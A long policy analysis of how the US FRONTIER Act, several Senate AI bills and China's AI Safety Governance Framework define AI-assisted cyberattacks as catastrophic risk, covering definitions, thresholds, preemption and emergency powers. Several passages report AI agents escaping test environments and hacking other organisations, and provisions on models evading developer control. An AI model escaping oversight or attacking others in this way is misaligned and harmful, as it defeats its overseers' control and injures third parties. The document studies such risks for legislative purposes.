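Under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a cyberattack that a person directs is generally not a catastrophic risk, however much a frontier model helps with it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would cover some of these attacks by adding "cyber weapon" to the part of the definition that covers a model's help with weapons. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The new term would affect more than disclosure, because the bill would also let the Commerce Department halt a model and would displace much of the states' frontier AI law.

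### What the new term brings in

Section 2(6) of the U.S. House of Representatives bill keeps the states' harm thresholds, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. It also keeps their autonomy provision almost word for word, so an unsupervised cyberattack counts, as it does in Illinois. But its assistance provision covers a model that provides "assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear "or cyber weapon".

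Illinois's definition leaves out the $3 billion attack by a gang that supervised its model at every step. The House bill would cover that attack if the gang's malicious code counts as a cyber weapon and the gang could not have gotten the same help from public sources.

The clause still covers only some stages of an attack. Writing malicious code and deploying it are clearly "development" and "release", but choosing victims or negotiating a ransom is probably neither. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and deletes a company's records may not use anything a court would call a weapon, even if a model guided each step.

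### What "not publicly available" takes out

California's test is whether a model's help with a weapon is "expert-level", while the House bill's test is whether the help is publicly available. Under the House bill, expert-level help would not count if anyone could find it online, but fairly basic help could count if nobody else offered it.

This excludes much of the help a model could give with hacking, because exploits for known flaws, leaked malicious code and tutorials are all easy to find. A model that discovers an unknown flaw and writes an exploit for it is giving help that nobody could have downloaded. A harder case is a model that turns published fragments of code into a working tool for one particular network. This help should probably count, because the assembled tool is not public.

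A developer could also argue that help is publicly available once anyone can download an open-weight model that provides it. On this reading, most new hacking abilities would fall outside the assistance limb within a year, given the short lag that AISI found between closed and open-weight models. The drafters do not seem to have intended this, because the definition's separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". They could close the gap by repeating that phrase in the assistance limb.

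### Three readings of "cyber weapon"

Section 2 defines neither "cyber weapon" nor "cyberattack". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) refers to a "CBRN or cyber weapon", using the usual abbreviation for the other four kinds, but does not explain the term either. At least three readings are possible:

- **Mass-destruction reading:** code capable of destruction comparable to that of the other listed weapons.
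- **Harmful-code reading:** any software made to damage, disable or lock computers or the equipment they control.
- **Attack-tool reading:** anything made for breaking into a computer, including an exploit that does no damage by itself.

The table applies them to four kinds of help, assuming that the attack meets the harm threshold and the help was not publicly available.

| What the model helps to make | Mass-destruction reading | Harmful-code reading | Attack-tool reading |
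|---|---|---|---|
| Code that makes power-station equipment destroy itself | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software that locks companies' files for ransom | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |
| An exploit for a browser flaw, with no damaging code attached | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Emails that trick staff into giving up passwords | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |

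Courts often interpret a word in a list by the other items, which here are weapons that can kill thousands of people. That favours the mass-destruction reading. But the harm threshold already limits the definition to disasters, so "weapon" need not be read as a further limit. The attack-tool reading stretches ordinary English, since it would count as weapons the exploits that engineers write to check whether a repair has worked. The harmful-code reading seems the best of the three, because it fits the word "release", which suits software better than a technique, and gives the new term a use beyond rare acts of sabotage.

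A developer would have to choose a reading of "cyber weapon" when it set the thresholds in its frontier AI framework, long before any court ruled on the term. The mass-destruction reading would mean the least testing. A new Under Secretary for AI Security at the Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for these frameworks and could presumably require tests for particular kinds of help with hacking. But Congress would do better to define "cyber weapon" itself, because the bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary do so and Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

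### The June draft had no cyber weapon

Obernolte and Trahan released a broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), seven weeks before they introduced the bill. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in section 101, does not use the term "cyber weapon".

| Element | June draft, section 101 | H.R. 9925, section 2 |
|---|---|---|
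| Link to the harm | Harm occurs "as a result of" what the model does | Developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm |
| Amount of harm | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same |
| Single incident | Not required | Required |
| Listed weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same four, plus cyber |
| Kind of help | "Not publicly available" | Same |
| Unsupervised conduct | Cyberattack, or conduct that would be one of four crimes | Same |
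| Evading control | Included | Same |
| Exclusions | Lawful federal activity | Lawful federal activity, public information, and harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute |
| Property | Tangible or intangible | Same, but lost equity value does not count |

The draft dealt with cybersecurity elsewhere, mostly as defence. It directed CAISI to examine ways to secure AI systems from cyberattack and ways to prevent people from using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "energy-security" threats. That list of threats also omitted help for human hackers.

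Some of the July changes broaden the coverage of cyberattacks, but the single-incident requirement narrows it. The requirement excludes campaigns of many smaller unsupervised attacks, which the draft could have counted together. The bill would also not cover criminals who use AI to attack more targets for a modest sum each, even if their software was a cyber weapon.

Rep. Lori Trahan's summary does not explain why the sponsors added the term. In a release from her office, cosponsor Erin Houchin tied the bill to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. That incident doesn't explain the addition, because the June draft already covered unsupervised conduct.

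### Duties by size of developer

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. They must publish and follow a framework, hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it, and send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.
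- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. They must also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization".

The incident rule is stricter than Illinois's about hacking. It counts loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If an agent escaped its developer's control, broke into a company and did $50 million of damage, the developer would have to report it. But if a user had told the agent to attack, the developer might not have lost control of it, and so might not have to report the attack.

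The bill also allows for restricted releases, which developers have used for models that are good at hacking. If a developer has security reasons for sharing a model with only a few partners under a confidentiality agreement, it may delay publishing its report, provided it sends the report to Commerce first.

The compute threshold is a weaker part of the Act. The Under Secretary may raise it by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the Act to a model that is good at hacking but was trained with less compute than the threshold.

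#### What a licensed verifier would judge

An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A verifier under the House bill would also assess whether the framework is adequate, and report at least every six months. If a company set its cyber threshold so high that no model could reach it, the verifier could identify that as a deficiency.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit the benchmarks and methods it planned to use and explain how it would keep them current. It could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. Verifiers could therefore replace outdated hacking benchmarks without new legislation. If a new ability made an earlier assessment wrong, the verifier would have seven days to report it.

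The standard the verifier applies is much less convincing. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance each year of contributing to a $5 billion cyberattack, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the model also brings $2 billion a year in benefits, it passes easily, even if the developer has ignored a cheap safeguard that would halve the risk. All the model's benefits seem to count, including those unrelated to security, so a popular general-purpose model could pass with poor protection against misuse.

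A verifier could not block a release. A developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then give its opinion of the response. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that AI companies would be the first to weigh the harms and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, but it credits the bill for letting the government intervene.

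### The power to halt a model

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could intervene by issuing an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding each time. If Commerce had published relevant testing methods, it would have to apply them before making that finding. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully violated one could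 go to prison for up to ten years.

The words "cyber weapon" matter most for the emergency power. Without them, the Secretary could act against a model that might attack by itself, but would have little basis for acting against one that was helping people write destructive code. The June draft's narrower definition mattered less because that draft contained no emergency power.

The imminence requirement may not restrain the Secretary much. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. On a literal reading, any model that presents a catastrophic risk also presents an imminent one. But a court would probably expect evidence of something more urgent, given the section's title and short deadlines.

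The Secretary of Commerce may restrict particular users or uses of a model without shutting it down completely. For example, an order could let approved hospitals and utilities keep using a model to find flaws while stopping the public from using it to write exploits. This power is weaker against open-weight models, because an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights.

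Section 8 would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic might have used this provision to challenge the export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration could have replied that it was acting on a different ground, to keep the models from foreign nationals. The cyber weapon wording would therefore give Commerce another reason to halt a model, but it would also bring more of the president's possible cyber measures under section 8's procedures.

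### What would happen to state definitions

Section 9(b) would preempt some state laws, meaning that federal law would displace them. States could not adopt or enforce rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, third-party audits, or incident reports. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for people and companies that use AI, and their protections for children.

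The clause does not mention definitions, so California's definition of catastrophic risk could remain law, but it would have little effect once the duties that depend on it were unenforceable. The word "new" is ambiguous and could exempt obligations that states had already imposed. The sponsors evidently do not want that result, since the summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

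Replacing those three laws would broaden the cyber trigger, because none of them covers help with a cyber weapon. It would also stop Michigan from enforcing most of its pending bill, which covers any cyberattack that a model assists, whether or not the attacker uses a cyber weapon.

The Act might not preempt a state ban on deploying dangerous models. Illinois's SB 3261 would forbid a large developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, which is not a requirement for disclosure, audits or incident reports. Another part of section 9 preserves state rules on deployers and users only if they place no substantive obligations on developers over a model's release. A developer would cite that condition to argue that the ban is preempted, but the condition limits an exception and does not itself preempt anything.

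The June draft would instead have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft would not override state frontier laws. The Forum reads it as affecting those laws most, which fits better with a clause that barred states even from "continuing in effect" such laws.

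### Objections and the sponsors' reply

Opponents of the June draft focused on preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that it would be a "generational mistake" and turn the current floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the technology industry would "weaponize" it in court against state measures.

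Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that the sponsors responded to criticism by narrowing preemption to the catastrophic-risk issues the federal framework covers, and that this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had objected to the draft. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules.

The new clause is narrower in subject, but it has no expiry date. For cyberattacks, the case for a single national definition is fairly strong, because a billion-dollar attack is unlikely to stay within one state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who opposes broad preemption, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But a permanent freeze on state rules is hard to justify when the meaning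 of "cyber weapon" is unclear. If courts chose the mass-destruction reading, states could not fill the gap with disclosure or audit rules, and Congress might take years to amend the definition.

### Trahan's rewrite and the new Congress

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. According to Politico, as relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits covering AI systems that help build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the cyber wording.

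Under a federal floor, someone would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who decides this among the matters to watch. Michigan's bill would be hard to judge because it is more protective than H.R. 9925 in covering attacks without a weapon, but less protective in setting a higher threshold for deaths and injuries. Whoever decides would have to choose whether to compare the two texts as a whole or provision by provision.

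Other House members are also working on AI legislation. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make NSA reviews compulsory regardless of how "cyber weapon" is defined. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of another AI bill. Beyer also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose more than two dozen members plan to help write legislation and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them.

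After the midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, so Trahan will need Obernolte's support less than she did in July. But 56 senators are too few to end a filibuster, and President Trump would still have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto. His administration has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in February it told Utah's Senate leader that Fiefia's frontier bill was "unfixable". It would probably also oppose a federal law that protected stricter state rules. Trahan may therefore have to choose between a bill that satisfies the states by letting them set stricter rules and one that Trump might sign because it stops them from doing so. Separate talks continue in the Senate.

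## Cyberattack on the Senate's lists of catastrophic AI risks

The House bill and the state laws define catastrophic risk by the number of deaths, the dollar amount of damage and a few qualifying causes. Senate proposals have more often listed a few extreme dangers that a federal agency would have to guard against, usually without setting a minimum amount of harm. Such a proposal covers a model's hacking ability if the list includes cyberattacks or a broader phrase that encompasses them. None of the Senate proposals has become law.

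### The four risks in the 2024 framework

On April 16, 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote to the leaders of a Senate working group on AI. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models guard against four extreme risks: the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) identifies King as co-chair of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a strategy against major cyberattacks.

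The framework would cover a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Because cybersecurity is on that list, the framework could cover a specialised model that only repairs software, though few specialised models need that much computation.

Developers would have to notify an oversight body before training a model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and get a licence before release. In deciding whether to grant a licence, the body could consider only whether those safeguards were sufficient. Licences would come in tiers, so a low-risk model might be released as open source, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. For example, a model that was very good at finding software flaws could be made available to security firms and hospitals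 but not to the public.

The senators did not define "cyber weapon", and neither does the House FRONTIER Act. But the senators' reasons for concern suggest a broad meaning. They wrote that bad actors could use models to create customised malicious software and to automate attacks "at a larger scale and higher speed", and they cited similar warnings from the FBI's director and the Department of Homeland Security. They were worried about software that automates common attacks, which is far less destructive than a weapon of mass destruction.

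A bipartisan Senate report that spring largely sidestepped the threat that AI might pose to human life, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, praised the senators but urged them to cover autonomous systems that people fail to control, as well as misuse. The framework covers a person who uses a model to build a cyber weapon but has no clear place for a model that attacks a network on its own, which is the opposite of the gap in California's law.

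### Baseline risk in the December 2024 bill

The four senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill based on the framework, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024. The bill adds radiological threats to the list and mostly uses the looser word "risks" instead of referring to weapons. For example, a model that helped an intruder use stolen passwords to delete a company's records could pose a cyber risk without helping anyone make a weapon.

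A new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation for developers to run before they deploy a model. The evaluation would assess whether the model could produce outputs that pose a greater cyber risk than "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a cyber threat without access to a covered frontier model.

Suppose testers ask people to break into a practice network. With ordinary tools, 5 percent succeed. With either a covered model already on sale or a new model, 30 percent succeed. The new model adds nothing to what attackers can already buy, but its success rate is still 25 percentage points above the baseline, because the baseline excludes help from every covered model. A developer therefore could not defend a dangerous model by arguing that a rival's model is just as dangerous. It could cite free hacking tools or smaller models below the 10^26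 threshold, and the baseline would rise as those smaller models improved.

The bill doesn't specify whose ability sets the baseline. If a model raises novices' success rate from 5 to 30 percent but professionals' only from 80 to 85 percent, the choice of testers could determine the result. Human ability is also an awkward baseline for an AI agent that attacks without being asked, so MIRI's objection still partly applies.

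The Office could review a model for up to 90 days and then prohibit its deployment if it posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of the listed kinds to national security. Those risks could include the gang's supervised $3 billion attack, which the California and Illinois definitions leave out, if officials considered it a danger to national security.

A developer could ask for a second review and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each stage could take another 90 days, so a developer that used both could wait about nine months for a final answer. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task leading models can finish doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would nearly quadruple in nine months, and the Office might rule on a model whose hacking ability had become ordinary.

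Under this bill, the Office could not require developers to use its evaluation to test for any risk that was not on the list. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, describes the bill as dealing only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the sponsors introduced it.

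### Broader wording in later Senate proposals

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the programme would cover models above 10^26 operations and expire after seven years, and developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day.

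Legisletter summarises the purpose of the tests as finding dangerous behaviour. That phrase clearly covers an agent that breaks out of its test environment and into a stranger's network, but less clearly covers a model that writes malicious code for a criminal, since that model is doing what its user wants.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a much wider draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the draft would create an evaluation programme with the same name in the same department, to study loss of control and "possible weaponization by adversaries". A foreign state's use of a model to attack American networks would fit that description fairly well, but an ordinary ransomware gang might not count as an adversary. The draft would also put a duty of care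 on developers and let state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue them over defective design, so the victim of an AI-assisted attack might have a claim even if the attack fell outside the Energy Department's programme.

#### Warner's bill and the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. The bill has no list of risks. It covers any model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the national economy, or public health or safety. This is the general condition from Biden's 2023 order without its three examples, one of which was offensive cyber operations. The bill also omits the computing threshold and the word "easily", so the definition could cover a small model that becomes dangerous only after a great deal of work.

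A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the technical evaluations that determine which capabilities count. These would almost certainly include hacking, because the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA would choose some of the board's members. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would also run a test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure could check how a new model affected their systems. The NSA would then give developers voluntary guidance on several threats, including foreign actors who use a model to break into infrastructure operators' computer systems.

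King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the bill would require access but not approval. A developer could release a model that the NSA considered dangerous, as long as the agency had been given access to it first. The penalty clause is less clear, because it sets a fine of at least $100,000 for each day that a model is available without the developer having obtained the NSA's guidance, which the bill calls voluntary. If the NSA took three months to issue guidance, a developer that had given access on time would have to argue that the fine did not apply because it had broken no duty.

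Warner later introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. A Republican objection then blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills in the Senate, Belmore (2026) reported on October 1 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Warner's health care cybersecurity bill passed.

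### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The most serious attempt at a bipartisan Senate bill came in September 2026, in negotiations among Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

Reuters reported the main terms the next day, citing Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers would have a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. Reuters also reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*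 (2026) that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof of a developer's precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine which precautions would count as reasonable.

Cruz wrote on X that the three negotiators were working on legislation to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He did not mention cyberattacks, but a social media post is weak evidence that the negotiators had dropped them from the Senate's usual list. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted on September 14 that nobody had published a text. Cruz also left out chemical weapons and loss of control, so he may have been giving two vivid examples rather than a full list.

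Other descriptions of the talks were broader. Blackburn wrote that month in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (2026) that the senators' legislation would keep AI under human control and prevent dangerous foreign actors from abusing it. One of her reasons for Congress to act was that AI agents had broken out of their tests and hacked other organisations. Twenty advocacy groups raised the same incidents in a September 16 letter to the Senate, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups referred to models "committing cybersecurity crimes" and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits.

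If the bill's federal duty left out cyberattacks, the effect would depend on whether its preemption clause, which displaces state law, left them out too. Reuters' sources said that states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, and one aide gave the design of nuclear or biological weapons as an example. If the clause left out cyberattacks, California could keep enforcing its rules about them. If the clause covered them, Congress would remove the state rules on unsupervised cyberattacks without replacing them.

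President Trump said on September 14 that existing law was adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a new one. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) doubted in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. As of early December, the negotiators do not appear to have published a bill.

### Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft

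Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework on October 7. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists catastrophic risks that federal standards must address, starting with "AI-enabled cyberattacks." Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats follow, then loss of human control, automated self-improvement and agents that escape secure test environments. "AI-enabled" plausibly covers both an attack that a person directs and one that an agent carries out alone.

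NIST would write the standards, and a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met them. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that developers would also have to report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities. Such an incident could be a test in which a model proved unexpectedly good at hacking, even if nobody was harmed. The framework is an outline and sets no threshold for "dangerous".

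Democrats won the Senate, and MeriTalk noted before the election that Cantwell could return as the committee's chair if they did. A Senate bill in 2027 is therefore more likely to start from her list than from Cruz's.

Anthropic has also been offering lawmakers a draft bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report of October 16, says the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a model evading its developer's control, or a cyberattack. As reported, the draft does not require the attack to be unsupervised, so it would cover the gang's $3 billion attack. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute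 for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Wording that covers cyber | What would follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Development of cyber weapons | Safeguards, then a licence before release | Became the December 2024 bill |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Cyber risks above a baseline | Evaluation, review and a possible ban | Lapsed in January 2025 |
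| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Dangerous behaviour (Legisletter's summary) | Compulsory federal testing | Referred to committee; not enacted |
| Blackburn draft, March 2026 | Possible weaponization by adversaries | Federal evaluation; a duty of care | Discussion draft |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | Serious risk to national security, with no list | NSA access 21 days before release | Not enacted |
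| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September 2026 | Unknown | Duty of care; power to block a release | No published text |
| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Federal standards and an audit before release | Outline |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Cyberattack above a harm threshold | Court order halting the model | Private proposal |

### Ranking cyber with weapons of mass destruction

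The argument for putting cyber on the same list as biological and nuclear weapons is mostly about scale. In each case, AI might let a few people do what once took a large organisation. Romney and his colleagues quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who told a Senate committee in 2023 that a small group with powerful AI tools could secretly develop "a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes much further and fears, according to Reuters, that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. Government testers have published nothing close to this. The models they tested have completed attacks on small, undefended practice networks.

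Critical infrastructure is a stronger reason to list cyberattack as a catastrophic risk. Hospitals, banks and power companies often run the same software, so one flaw can expose thousands of them at once. An attack that shuts down emergency rooms can kill people, as a weapon can. Warner's test-bed for infrastructure operators reflects this concern.

The main counterargument is that defenders use the same skills. Romney and his colleagues accepted that powerful models may benefit cyber defence, but still put cyber on their list. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomes Cantwell's plan for government and industry to build defensive AI tools, and prefers flexible, voluntary NIST standards to mandates on developers. He does not directly dispute the comparison with weapons of mass destruction, but his reasoning points to a real difference between cyber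 and biological risks. Thousands of engineers need to know whether their software has an exploitable flaw, and blocking a model that finds flaws would leave some of them unrepaired. Hardly anyone, by contrast, has a legitimate need for instructions on making a pathogen deadlier.

Opponents could also argue that harm from hacking is usually financial and reversible, because companies can restore files from backups and insurers or courts can compensate victims. No senator in these debates appears to have made this argument publicly, though it is consistent with a proposal Hawley outlined in late September. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wants companies to pay when agents they designed recklessly "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank. Under his plan, prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and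 failed to build reasonable safeguards. The plan does not rank cyberattacks against other risks, and it could apply to attacks far too small to count as catastrophic.

Liability works well for a bank that loses a day's business, but it is poorly suited to patients' deaths during an outage or to an attack that costs more than the developer is worth. The point about reversible harm is therefore a good reason to set a high harm threshold, as Anthropic's draft does, but not to leave cyberattacks off the list. The point about defence matters more, because it affects what the government should do once it finds a dangerous model. Keeping a model from everyone may be right if it can design a pathogen. If the danger is hacking, the tiered licences of the 2024 framework seem better, since they would let hospitals and software companies use the model to repair their systems before criminals could get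 access to it.

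## Cyberattack misuse in China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework also lists risks, and both versions include help with cyberattacks. TC260, China's national standards committee on cybersecurity, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The list is much longer than those in the Senate proposals, ranging from biased training data to nuclear weapons. The framework does not require a licence or a government test for models that pose a listed risk. Both versions are guidance and carry no penalties of their own.

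### The entry on cyberattacks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, data and computer systems, including flaws that let an outsider steal or tamper with a model. Application risks come from how people use AI, and TC260 sorts them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. "Risks of abuse for cyberattacks" is one of five entries under cyberspace risks. The other four include false information and office workers pasting confidential data into a chatbot.

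In its two-sentence entry on cyberattack misuse, the AI Safety Governance Framework describes AI that launches attacks automatically or makes attackers more efficient, and gives six examples: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks, and social engineering (manipulating people into giving an attacker access). It claims that these uses "lower the threshold for cyberattacks" and make defence harder. "Threshold" here means the skill and effort an attack takes, not a legal cutoff.

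TC260 gives no evidence for the claim about skill. Hacking tests like those of the UK's AI Security Institute support it only indirectly, because they measure what a model can do by itself rather than how much it helps a beginner.

The entry covers cases that the US state laws leave out. It applies regardless of human supervision, so it includes the $3 billion attack by a gang that directs its model at every step. It also sets no minimum amount of damage, so it includes a teenager who uses a chatbot to write one phishing email to a school. TC260 could write the entry this broadly because no compulsory duty depends on it. A legislature that copied the wording into a law with fines would have to decide which minor cases must be reported.

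### Cyber weapons, in Washington's words

Version 1.0 mentions hacking again under real-world risks, in an entry on the misuse of dual-use (civilian and military) items and technologies. The entry first describes AI making it much easier for non-experts to obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It then describes AI "designing cyber weapons that launch network attacks on a wide range of potential targets" by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

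This is very close to the cyber clause in Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued about ten months earlier, which also referred to automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against "a wide range of potential targets". TC260 does not cite the order, but coincidence seems unlikely. China Daily later presented version 2.0 as a step toward international norms, though TC260 had apparently already moved toward them on cyber weapons a year earlier.

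In Biden's order, the wording TC260 borrowed helped define a class of model whose developers had to report to the government. The framework instead uses it to describe a kind of misuse, whatever model is involved, and omits the order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters.

They also give some meaning to "cyber weapon", which the House FRONTIER Act leaves undefined. Under TC260's description, a program that spreads by finding and exploiting flaws in thousands of companies' software is clearly a cyber weapon. Code written to wreck the equipment of one particular power station might not be, since it has a single target. A court that read the House bill's term to cover only code as destructive as the other listed weapons could easily reach the opposite result in both cases.

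TC260 does not explain how the two entries differ. Both include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The dual-use entry refers to serious risks to national security, economic security and public health, so it is presumably meant for the worst attacks, but TC260 gives no numerical threshold for "serious".

### Countermeasures and who applies them

A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with technical countermeasures. For cyberattacks it lists only one, a mechanism to prevent interference with a running model so that its outputs stay reliable. This protects the model from attackers but does very little for a hospital attacked with the model's help, because a reliable output may be a working exploit. The stated aim of reliable output suggests that the drafters had sabotage of the model in mind, although one could argue that tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards is also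 a kind of interference that the mechanism should prevent.

The framework's measures against dual-use misuse fit cyberattacks better. It recommends that providers limit a service to what its users need and remove features that people might abuse, so a customer-service chatbot would have no reason to write exploits. It also recommends that providers get better at tracing what people end up using AI systems for, but its examples there are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, not cyber weapons.

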